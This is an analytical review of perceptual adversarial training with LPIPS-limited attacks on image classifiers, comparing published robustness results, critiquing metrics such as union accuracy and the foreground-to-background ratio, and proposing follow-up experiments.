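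PAT comes close to using a robust metric when the classifier being trained also measures the LPIPS distance, because the features that define the limit become more robust as the classifier does. But training then changes both the classifier and the size of the ball, so comparing this version with PAT limited by a fixed AlexNet cannot isolate the benefit of a robust metric. To isolate it, researchers would need to train otherwise identical classifiers, one with a fixed ordinary metric and one with a fixed robust metric, with limits set so that people find the changes equally visible.

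## Training experiments: robustness learned from LPIPS-limited attacks

A distance that matches human vision imperfectly can still be a useful limit for training. It is useful if a classifier trained on attacks within the limit also withstands unseen attacks, meaning types of attack not used in its training.

### How PAT trains a classifier

PAT, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, trains a classifier on images from Fast-LPA, the faster version of LPA. Fast-LPA takes ten gradient steps. The early steps mainly change the image to fool the classifier, and the later ones move it back towards the LPIPS ball as the penalty for leaving the ball grows.

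In self-bounded PAT, the classifier itself measures the LPIPS distance, instead of a fixed AlexNet. A ten-step attack then takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for ordinary PGD. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100.

PAT attacks only the images the classifier already gets right, because training on attacked versions of every image lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, attacking every image lowered that accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%, although it made the classifier more robust.

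### The 2021 results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their classifiers with five attacks that PAT does not train on. Their main measure, union accuracy, is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100. StAdv is an attack that slightly shifts parts of the image.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | All five (union) |
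|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

PAT's advantage over L2 training comes entirely from StAdv and recolouring. On the other three attacks, L2 training does about as well or slightly better. Self-bounded PAT leads L2 training by 7 points in average accuracy over the five attacks (46.4% to 39.5%) and by 20 points in union accuracy. The union lead is larger because union accuracy can't exceed a classifier's lowest accuracy on any single attack, which is 22.8% for L2 training.

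Laidlaw and colleagues also report mean accuracy on unseen attacks, but those figures exaggerate PAT's lead. When a classifier has trained on one of the test attacks, the published mean leaves that attack out of the sum but appears to divide by the full number of attacks. For L2 training on ImageNet-100, the published mean is 31.5%, although the accuracies on the four unseen attacks average 39.2%. Self-bounded PAT averages 48.6% on the same four attacks, so its lead is about 9 points, not the published 15. The union figures do not have this problem.

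On CIFAR-10, where the test left out the JPEG attack, union accuracy was 27.8% for PAT with AlexNet, 21.9% for self-bounded PAT, 4.0% for L2 training and 1.0% for L-infinity training. A classifier trained on all four test attacks, using the most damaging one for each image, reached 21.4%. Self-bounded PAT matched it without training on any of those attacks, and in about a quarter of the time.

On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 82.4% for self-bounded PAT, 85.0% for L2 training and 94.8% for ordinary training. But on ImageNet-100, it doubled the union accuracy of L2 training without losing accuracy on unaltered images.

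### Coverage and the size of the ball

Laidlaw and colleagues explain these results by the LPIPS distances of different types of attack. They generated adversarial examples with all five attacks on ImageNet-100 and measured how far each was from its original image. The L2 and L-infinity distances differed enormously between types, but the LPIPS distances were about equal for attacks that people found similarly visible. An L2 ball would have to be huge to contain all these attacks, and a classifier trained on it would perform poorly, whereas a moderate LPIPS ball nearly covers them.

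If this is right, resistance to an attack should improve as the LPIPS ball grows to include it. CIFAR-10 results from two papers allow a check. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained PAT with an AlexNet limit of 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues used limits of 0.7 and 1. The test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13.

| AlexNet limit in training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
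|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Accuracy under StAdv rises steeply with the limit, as the explanation predicts. But accuracy on unaltered images falls by 15 points, and accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks falls by 10 or 11 points. With the smallest limit, PAT is no better than L2 training, which had 4.0% union accuracy and 85.0% accuracy on unaltered images. The results therefore depend heavily on the size of the LPIPS limit, not only on the use of LPIPS.

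The size of the image changes used in training also explains a result that surprised Laidlaw and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained using PAT with AlexNet withstood StAdv better than one trained on StAdv (64.5% to 53.9%). When they doubled the strength of StAdv in training and left the test unchanged, the StAdv-trained classifier reached 76.1%. It still had almost no resistance to the other attacks, so larger changes alone do not produce PAT's resistance to many kinds of attack.

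### Replacing LPIPS with the L2 norm

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept the penalty from Fast-LPA but measured distance with the L2 norm. For each training image, their attack looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

They objected to LPIPS because attackers can fool the network inside it and because, they argued, it steers changes towards the background. The L2 norm, by contrast, treats all pixels alike.

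The search takes five steps, during which the penalty weight rises from a tenth of λ and the step size shrinks. At each step the attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the step size alone controls how far the image moves. Each step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, which makes the attack considerably faster than Fast-LPA.

This attack sets no maximum size for δ. It makes large changes to images that the classifier confidently gets right and almost none to images that it confidently gets wrong. Fast-LPA does this too, whereas PGD changes every image by about the same amount.

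Azizmalayeri and Rohban adjusted the strength of the training attacks until the classifiers had similar accuracy on unaltered images, about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet-100. This makes the comparison fairer, because a method's greater robustness can't simply be the result of lower accuracy on unaltered images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with the average L2 size of each attack's changes. Elastic is another attack that warps the image, and PGD₀ changes only a few pixels.

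| Test attack | L2 size | L2, hard limit | PAT | L2, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.00 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 54.2% |
| L-infinity | 1.56 | 45.6% | 43.2% | 48.1% |
| JPEG | 2.07 | 60.1% | 48.2% | 61.4% |
| Recolouring | 2.18 | 53.6% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| StAdv | 3.67 | 19.7% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| Blur | 5.68 | 58.4% | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Elastic | 7.87 | 26.7% | 34.0% | 36.8% |
| PGD₀ | 7.87 | 63.3% | 57.2% | 63.4% |
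| Random noise | 12.39 | 52.3% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| **Mean of the last seven** | | 47.72% | 49.44% | 55.37% |

The mean excludes L2 and L-infinity attacks because some of the compared methods trained on them. On ImageNet-100, the mean over eight unseen attacks was 40.51% for the L2 penalty, 37.35% for PAT and 33.44% for the hard L2 limit. The later journal version, *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2023), reports the same leads of 5.9 and 3.2 points over the next-best method.

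PAT beats the L2 penalty on StAdv on CIFAR-10, but not on Elastic, although both attacks move pixels. Much of the L2 penalty's lead comes from noise and blur, which aren't attacks in the usual sense because they aren't optimized to do the most damage. Without them, its lead over PAT shrinks from 5.9 to 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.2 to 1.6 on ImageNet-100. The penalty still beats PAT on all six remaining unseen attacks on ImageNet-100.

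Azizmalayeri and Rohban mostly used PGD to test L2 and L-infinity robustness. When they switched to the stronger AutoAttack, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, but the L2 penalty still gave higher accuracy than PAT on both datasets. They did not test stronger versions of the unseen attacks.

### The missing combination

Azizmalayeri and Rohban conclude that the penalty form of the attack matters more than the LPIPS distance. Testing this requires four kinds of training, but they ran only three. The table gives mean accuracy on unseen attacks, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet-100.

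| | LPIPS | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 49.44% / 37.35% | 55.37% / 40.51% |
| Hard limit | not tested | 47.72% / 33.44% |

With the L2 norm, changing from a hard limit to a penalty adds 7.7 points on CIFAR-10. With a penalty, changing from LPIPS to L2 adds 5.9 points. There is no result for LPIPS with a hard limit, so we can't tell whether the penalty also helps with LPIPS.

Laidlaw and colleagues came close to testing the missing combination. They added a projection step to self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 to keep every training image within the LPIPS limit of 0.5. Union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, and mean accuracy on the four test attacks fell from 45.6% to 41.4%. Without the projection, some training images exceeded the limit, so the higher accuracy may come at least partly from training on larger changes rather than from the penalty itself.

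They trained without projection at a lower limit of 0.4 to separate the two effects. Union accuracy was 4.9% and mean accuracy was 36.3%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images as the projected version. When the changes were roughly comparable in size, the hard limit did no worse than the penalty. These figures can't go directly into the empty cell, because the network and the test attacks were different and Fast-LPA still uses its penalty before the projection. But the results suggest that with LPIPS, the penalty helps mainly by allowing larger changes.

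The average size of the changes does not explain the penalty's benefit with the L2 norm, since the penalty attack's changes averaged 1.31 and the hard-limit classifier trained with a radius of 1.3. The way the penalty attack varies the size of changes between images seems to explain only a little. Azizmalayeri and Rohban gave hard-limit L2 training a smaller radius for images that the classifier was less likely to get right, which raised the mean only from 47.72% to 48.56%. Other features of the penalty attack's search, such as its loss and shrinking steps, may explain some of the rest.

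The results also do not isolate a background bias in LPIPS. Replacing LPIPS with L2 changes how much each kind of distortion adds to the measured distance everywhere in the image, as well as how much foreground changes count relative to background changes.

### Union accuracy and average accuracy

Laidlaw and colleagues' main figures are union accuracies, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack. Azizmalayeri and Rohban instead average accuracy over attacks, and the "union mean" column in their tables is also an average. If two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the images, its average accuracy is 50%. Its union accuracy is also 50% if both attacks succeed on the same images, but 0% if they succeed on opposite halves.

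A higher average therefore doesn't guarantee a higher union accuracy. Based on Azizmalayeri and Rohban's figures for the four attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, union accuracy is at most 41.6% for the L2 penalty and at most 43.2% for PAT. The true values could be much lower, and either method could have the higher union accuracy.

Union accuracy is the better measure when an attacker can try every attack on an image and keep whichever works, while average accuracy suits a classifier that faces one attack at a time, each equally often. The average depends on which attacks the researchers include, so adding several kinds of noise would favour a method that handles noise well.

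### The envelope-theorem argument

Azizmalayeri and Rohban offer a theoretical reason why their penalty should help against unseen attacks. Let L(ε) be the highest loss an attacker can cause with a change of L2 size at most ε. Suppose the penalty attack makes a change of L2 size p and an unseen attack makes one of size u. The unseen attack's loss is then at most L(u).

The envelope theorem, a result about how the best achievable value changes when a constraint is relaxed, says that the slope of L at p equals the penalty weight λ. When u is close to p, this gives

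$$\text{loss from the unseen attack}\;\le\;L(u)\;\lesssim\;L(p)+\lambda\,|u-p|$$

Training lowers L(p). If λ is small as well, a slightly larger attack can't raise the loss by much.

The first inequality always holds, but the second is an approximation that works only near p. Here p is 1.31. The L2 and L-infinity attacks, at 1.00 and 1.56, are close enough for the argument to be plausible. StAdv's changes are almost three times as large as p and the random noise is more than nine times as large. (The size given for PGD₀ is probably a copying error. It is identical to Elastic's, and if the attack changes at most ten pixels, as its limit suggests, the size can't exceed about 5.5.)

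The classifier's own results show that the bound is of little use for large changes. Its accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 62.4% at a radius of 0.75 to 46.5% at 1.25. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at a radius of about 2.7. Yet the classifier was right on 41.6% of images under StAdv and 52.9% with random noise. It withstood those changes because they are far less damaging than the worst changes of the same size, a difference the argument does not account for.

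If the argument explained why the penalty helps, the gain over hard-limit L2 training should also be largest for attacks close to 1.31 in size. Instead, the gains were largest for attacks to which the approximation does not apply, at 21.8 points for StAdv and 10.2 for Elastic, compared with only 2.7 for L2 attacks and 2.5 for L-infinity attacks.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban also estimated the slope for seven of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. The one trained with their own method had the lowest slope, 0.38, compared with 0.76 for PAT and 0.86 for the hard L2 limit. But the L-infinity-trained classifier had the second-lowest slope, 0.63, and the second-worst mean accuracy on unseen attacks, 40.84%. A low slope may help, but it doesn't predict well how the classifiers rank on unseen attacks.

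### Adding variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues kept the LPIPS ball and changed what the classifier learns from it. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the most damaging image in the ball. Their variation regularisation also looks for the two images in the ball whose outputs differ most, and penalises that difference. If h(x) is the classifier's list of class scores before they become probabilities, training minimises the average of

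$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the regularisation and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in Fast-LPA.

The method is based on a proof that the extra loss from a larger, unseen perturbation set is at most a constant times the variation of h over that set. The larger set is unavailable during training, so training can only reduce the variation over the known set, which helps if the two variations rise and fall together. Dai and colleagues prove that such a relationship exists between pixel-norm balls when h is linear, but they acknowledge that it is uncertain for neural networks and that their bound can be loose.

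The effect on PAT was large when the LPIPS limit was small. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with AlexNet as the backbone. LPA attacked all the classifiers with a limit of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered | L2 | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, limit 0.5 | 86.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| With regularisation | 85.1% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| PAT, limit 1 | 71.6% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
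| With regularisation | 72.5% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

Regularisation with a limit of 0.5 gave nearly the same union accuracy as plain PAT with a limit of 1, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 13.5 points higher. A classifier can therefore resist test attacks that lie outside the ball it was trained on. This result and the L2-penalty classifier's good result on StAdv both weaken the coverage explanation.

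The benefit also appears in training without LPIPS. When Dai and colleagues added the same term to L2 training with a smaller network, union accuracy on a different set of attacks rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

### Later benchmarks

The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a classifier must not have trained on. A classifier's score is its average accuracy over eight attacks, including optimised snowflakes, wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. In a study, people chose the correct class for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. The table gives results for ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes.

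| Training | Unaltered | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity attacks | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 attacks | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT leads L2 training by only 1.2 points here, although PAT also does better on unaltered images. The paper's main text gives the best pixel-norm baseline as 22.6%, which would make the lead 3.6 points, but that figure disagrees with the paper's full results. The L2 classifier was trained with a radius of about 19, four times the L2 limit that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their ImageNet-100 tests. Training with a larger L2 radius may therefore provide some of PAT's advantage. The benchmark also reports an average, which tends to show a smaller gap than union accuracy.

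Other methods also beat plain pixel-norm training. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined L-infinity training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with patterned images. This raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1% and also improved accuracy on unaltered images.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It scores a classifier's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on exactly that attack. PAT with variation regularisation and plain PAT had the two highest scores on their worst attacks, but these were only 3.30 and 3.04. None of the 16 classifiers did better than random guessing on its worst attack.

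By average score over all the attacks, the classifiers trained with LPIPS ranked between fourth and sixth. The best average was 67.76, from a classifier trained on several pixel norms with extra data. The LPIPS classifiers also had some of the lowest accuracies on unaltered images, at about 72%. The comparison slightly favoured them because the nine attack types included LPIPS attacks, which they had trained on. PAT, however, had the best score of all 16 classifiers on StAdv, which fits the earlier results.

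In the same benchmark, longer PAT training improved the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the classifiers became more vulnerable to Elastic attacks. With a million synthetic training images, PAT reached an average score of 69.14, which the paper calls the best result so far. But that test used weaker pixel-norm attacks than the main ranking, so this score is not directly comparable with those in the ranking.

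PAT seems to have had no comparable test in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how the method compares with current defences or with classifiers built on much larger pre-trained networks. Scale alone can raise scores on ImageNet-UA. DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model with no adversarial training, averaged 27.7% on the full 1,000-class version, twice the 13.9% of a ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks. But AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero with L-infinity changes of only 2/255.

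## Where LPIPS-limited attacks change the image

Azizmalayeri and Rohban separately measured where LPIPS-limited attacks change the image, to test whether the LPIPS limit shifts those changes towards the background. The training experiments could not show this because they compared classifiers' accuracy. This appears to be the only published measurement of its kind for LPIPS-limited attacks.

They hypothesise that the internal layers of a trained network respond mainly to the main object. A change to the background then barely changes the activations and adds little to the LPIPS distance. An attack that has to keep this distance small will therefore tend to change the background. They consider this a fault in a training attack, because they think a distance should not favour any kind of change in advance.

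The premise is plausible but too simple. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested classifiers on images with different amounts of foreground and background information, and found that they depend on backgrounds even when the object is present. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg et al., 2019) ran an attack that could alter only background pixels, which cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.17% to 59.26%. Backgrounds clearly affect a network's activations, though perhaps less than objects do. The hypothesis also leaves out LPIPS's rescaling of the activations at each position, which can magnify changes to a plain background.

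### The foreground-to-background ratio

Azizmalayeri and Rohban use a second network to estimate, for each pixel i of the unaltered image, the probability pᵢ that it belongs to the main object. With δᵢ for the attack's change to that pixel, they define

$$\text{F2B}(\delta)=\frac{\sum_i|\delta_i|\,p_i\,\big/\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i|\delta_i|\,(1-p_i)\,\big/\sum_i(1-p_i)}$$

This is the ratio of average changes from the theory section, with each pixel divided between the two regions. A pixel with a foreground probability of 0.8 counts as 80% foreground and 20% background. The table shows the calculation for an invented four-pixel image.

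| Pixel | Foreground probability p | Size of change | Foreground part | Background part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The foreground and background probabilities each add up to two pixels. The average change is 4.8/2 = 2.4 in the foreground and 3.2/2 = 1.6 in the background, so F2B is 2.4/1.6 = 1.5.

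Azizmalayeri and Rohban describe F2B as the ratio of the total change in the foreground to the total change in the background, but their formula compares averages. The difference matters for small objects. If an object fills a quarter of the image and every pixel changes equally, the ratio of totals is 1/3, while the formula gives 1.

They report these average ratios:

| Dataset | LPIPS | L2 penalty |
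|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

All four averages are above 1, so by this measure both L2 and LPIPS attacks change a foreground pixel more than a background pixel, but the difference is smaller with LPIPS. If the object fills half the image, its share of the total change drops from 63% with L2 to 59% with LPIPS on CIFAR-10, and from 54% to 51% on ImageNet-100.

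We would expect a ratio above 1 if classifiers rely more on the object than on its surroundings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, attacked classifiers by changing a single pixel in either the foreground or the background. The foreground was far more vulnerable on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although changing some background pixels also changed the classification.

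The ImageNet-100 figure of 1.06 is too close to 1 to support much of a conclusion about a typical image, because averaging ratios gives more weight to those above 1. Suppose an attack changes the foreground 1.4 times as much as the background in half the images, and the reverse in the other half. The foreground-to-background ratios are 1.4 and 0.71, which average 1.06 even though the attack has no overall bias towards either region.

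### The size of the shift

The two-region model from the theory section gives a rough estimate of the LPIPS bias that would produce these figures. In that model, weighting the foreground more heavily divides the L2 attack's F2B by the foreground's relative weight. That weight would be about 1.19 on CIFAR-10 (1.69/1.42) and about 1.09 on ImageNet-100 (1.16/1.06).

On this reading, the same small pixel change would add 19% more to the squared LPIPS distance in the foreground than in the background on CIFAR-10, and 9% more on ImageNet-100. These numbers are illustrative rather than measurements of LPIPS, because the model has only two uniform regions and describes a single small step, while the reported figures are averages over complete attacks on real images.

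The same figures could also arise without any preference for the background, because an attack's F2B moves towards 1 whenever it spreads its changes more evenly. For example, if an L2 attack changes each foreground pixel by 1.69 units and each background pixel by 1 unit, its F2B is 1.69. Adding 0.64 units to the change in every pixel lowers F2B to 1.42.

The two explanations could be tested on images where the L2 attack already favours the background. If the metric penalises foreground changes more heavily, the F2B of these images should fall further below 1, whereas if it spreads changes more evenly, their F2B should rise towards 1. Azizmalayeri and Rohban report only averages over all images, which cannot show which happened.

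### How good are the masks?

For CIFAR-10, Azizmalayeri and Rohban took the design of their segmentation network from a blog post, *Learning to segment CIFAR10* (Lehman, 2019). Lehman modified a ResNet-18 to give class scores for each part of an image instead of one set for the whole. He trained it only on image labels such as "dog" or "ship", without hand-drawn object outlines, and turned its scores into a map of what he calls the model's attention. After ten rounds of training, he described the performance as "passable" and thought it premature to call the approach a great method for segmentation.

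This kind of map shows which parts of the picture a classifier uses, which may not match the object's outline. If the network recognises dogs mainly by their faces, the map may count the rest of the dog as background. A lower F2B could then mean that the attack moved from the dog's face to its body, rather than from the dog to the lawn. The map is also too coarse to follow an outline closely, because Lehman's network computes its scores on an 8 by 8 grid and enlarges the result to 32 by 32 pixels.

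The source of the ImageNet-100 masks is less clear. Azizmalayeri and Rohban say they used the same architecture as Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016). *Paying More Attention to Attention*, the paper they cite, is about improving a small classifier by making it imitate a larger one's attention maps, not about segmentation. Azizmalayeri and Rohban do not explain how they obtained foreground probabilities from such a network. They show some of the CIFAR-10 masks and call the performance decent, but do not report mask accuracy on either dataset.

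Uncertain masks can make a real shift look smaller because they mix the two regions. In the four-pixel example, a mask that assigned the first two pixels entirely to the foreground and the last two to the background would give an F2B of 2.5/1.5, or 1.67, instead of 1.5. If the regions on CIFAR-10 were equally large and the network gave every object pixel a foreground probability of 0.8 and every other pixel 0.2, the measured ratios of 1.42 and 1.69 would correspond to true ratios of about 1.81 and 2.49. The relative weight in the two-region model would then rise from 1.19 to 1.37. Poorer masks on ImageNet-100 could also explain why both of its ratios are closer to 1.

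### Other details the paper does not report

Azizmalayeri and Rohban do not name the classifier they attacked in this test, and an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one could give quite different ratios. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise to either the foreground or the background of images and compared the effects on many models. Adversarial training made ResNets, the family that Azizmalayeri and Rohban use for their classifiers, more sensitive to the background relative to the foreground. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that sensitivity to the foreground relative to the background falls as the L2 radius used in training grows.

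The paper does not specify whether both attacks targeted the same classifier or each targeted a classifier trained on that attack. If they shared a classifier, its sensitivity affects both ratios and the comparison is still meaningful. Otherwise, differences between the classifiers could account for some of the gap. The paper also does not specify whether the LPIPS distance came from AlexNet or from the attacked classifier, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPA behaves very differently depending on this choice.

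It is also unclear how much the two attacks differed apart from the distance they used. Azizmalayeri and Rohban sometimes call the LPIPS version LPA and sometimes describe it as an attack with LPIPS "as the penalty term". If they ran the standard LPA, its different step sizes and lack of a penalty inside the LPIPS ball could also have affected where the image changed.

The paper does not report whether the changes had the same total size. In its general evaluation on CIFAR-10, LPA's changes had an average L2 size of 2.45, compared with 1.31 for the L2-penalty attack. Doubling every change leaves F2B the same, but a larger attack can also distribute its changes differently, because pixel values cannot go beyond black or white and the loss gradient shifts as the image changes. An L2 attack of size 2.45 might therefore have had an F2B lower than 1.69, and running one would have shown how much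 of the gap is due to size.

The paper doesn't report the number of images or how much the ratios varied between them. If F2B had a standard deviation of 0.5 and each average came from 100 separate images, the gap of 0.10 on ImageNet-100 would be only 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it. With 5,000 images per average, the gap would be ten times its standard error. The gap of 0.27 on CIFAR-10 would be hard to attribute to chance in either case.

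### Related measurements

The closest comparable result for another perceptual metric suggests the opposite. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) limited attacks with a variant of SSIM and ran them on the ImageNet validation images. They set each attack strong enough to fool the classifier on nearly every image. They then used Grad-CAM++ to highlight the regions behind the classifier's decision and measured what share of the visibly distorted pixels lay in those regions.

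| Attack | Distorted pixels in important regions | Share of all pixels distorted |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, one step | 16.1% | 98.2% |
| L2, one step | 19.8% | 66.8% |
| L-infinity, PGD | 13.3% | 32.2% |
| L2, PGD | 16.7% | 30.2% |
| SSIM variant | 35.8% | 4.5% |

The one-step L-infinity attack distorted almost every pixel, so its 16.1% figure is roughly the share of the image that the important regions cover. The SSIM attack changed those regions about twice as often as chance would predict, while the L2 PGD attack changed them about as often as chance would predict.

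But this is weak evidence that an SSIM limit steers attacks towards the object. At the setting in the table, each step of the SSIM attack follows the same normalised gradient as an L2 step and changes the image in almost no other way. But the SSIM attack made much smaller changes, so only the places with the largest gradients would pass the distortion threshold. Most of the difference may come from the size of the changes. Pochimireddy and colleagues also used SSIM to decide which pixels were distorted, and SSIM penalises the same change more heavily in smooth areas, which are often background.

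*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) studied several attacks without a perceptual limit. It compared the average location of their changes with the average location of objects, and argued that most attacks search the whole image regardless of where the object is. It considered this especially true of attacks that limit the size of the largest change, such as L-infinity attacks, because they barely restrict how many pixels change.

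Other objects in an image can also affect where the changes fall. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second object to the background of a generated image. The attack scales each update to a fixed overall size, so if the new object affects the classifier's output, it takes up part of the update and leaves less for the main subject. F2B can therefore fall even when the distance metric stays the same, and an average over one set of images may not apply to another.

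No replication of the F2B comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. A better version could use object outlines instead of a classifier's attention maps. Moayeri and colleagues' dataset, RIVAL10, includes these outlines for about 26,000 images in ten classes. Researchers could run both attacks on the same classifier at matched L2 sizes and publish the ratio for each image.

### Does the shift affect robustness?

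Azizmalayeri and Rohban partly credit their method's success to removing this bias. Their L2-penalty classifier beat PAT on average against unseen attacks, and both its lead and the gap in F2B were larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. But two datasets are too few to establish a relationship between the lead and the gap, especially since the networks and test attacks also differed between them. None of the experiments changed only the location of the perturbations.

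The location of the changes can affect how strong an attack is. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) moves a fixed total amount of change towards the locations that matter most to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, raising the share in the most important tenth of the image from 10.7% to 28.2% increased the attack's success rate from 10.2% to 20.6%. Raising the share further, to 30.2%, lowered the success rate to 14.7%, so putting more of the change where the classifier was most sensitive did not always strengthen the attack.

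Training on background changes does not necessarily make a classifier less robust. Rothberg et al. trained models on images with adversarial backgrounds and report better accuracy on both adversarial and unaltered images in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows larger changes in the background than in the foreground, on the grounds that people are less likely to find them suspicious. Training on more background changes may help a classifier withstand such attacks.

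Researchers could test the effect of the background bias directly by training one classifier with an equally weighted L2 penalty and another with an L2 penalty that counts squared foreground changes 19% more heavily. In the two-region model, this extra weight reproduces the shift seen on CIFAR-10. If the second classifier lost much of the 5.9-point lead over PAT, the background bias would be a likely cause of PAT's lower accuracy. If it kept the lead, something else would have to be the cause, such as how LPIPS weighs different kinds of distortion.

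## How metrics score damage to the foreground and to the background

An attack's result depends on both the classifier and the metric that limits the attack. A more direct test of whether the metric favours one region is to damage either the main object or its surroundings and compare the scores.

### Damaging one region at a time

Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, ran this test in *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*. They wanted a metric for programs that render a scene from a new viewpoint, which often leave blurred or distorted patches.

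The researchers took about 500 ImageNet photographs, separated foreground from background with a segmentation model and checked the masks by hand. They then applied ten kinds of damage, including blur, pixelation, shadows and changes of brightness or colour, to only one region, the foreground or the background. They scored the results with DreamSim, LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score based on the average squared pixel difference).

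DreamSim penalised damage to the foreground more than damage to the background. The other three metrics hardly distinguished between the regions, and their scores depended mainly on the size of the damaged area. PSNR is a useful control because it weights every pixel equally. LPIPS showed much the same pattern as PSNR, although its backbone was trained to recognise objects.

The test could easily have missed a small preference. Wickrema and colleagues plot median scores against the size of the damaged area at one of their 20 severity levels, and do not quantify the difference between regions. A difference of 9% or 19%, as in the two-region estimates from the F2B ratios, might not be noticeable in such a plot. Also, a photograph's foreground and background differ in size unless each fills half of it, so comparing damaged areas of equal size otherwise means comparing different photographs.

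The same kind of damage can also change one region more than the other. Blurring removes a lot of detail from a dog's fur but almost nothing from a clear sky. The paper also does not name its LPIPS backbone, which makes the result harder to compare with others.

### What DreamSim and LPIPS respond to

Fu and colleagues had already reported DreamSim's greater sensitivity to the foreground when they introduced the metric. They replaced either the foreground or the background of the images in NIGHTS triplets with random noise, and counted how often DreamSim's choices changed. Its choices changed more often when the foreground was replaced. The noise left the outline of each region visible, so the test concerns colour, shading and texture more than shape. It covered only DreamSim, and nobody asked people to judge the altered triplets.

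A second test included LPIPS. For each triplet, Fu and colleagues checked whether the metric chose whichever of the two candidate images had foreground colours closer to those of the reference. They did the same for background colours. On photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled regions, they also compared the areas covered by "things", such as people and horses, and by "stuff", such as grass and sky. In the table, 50% is chance level.

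| Feature compared | DreamSim | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground colour, NIGHTS | 71.7% | 60.6% |
| Background colour, NIGHTS | 65.4% | 62.0% |
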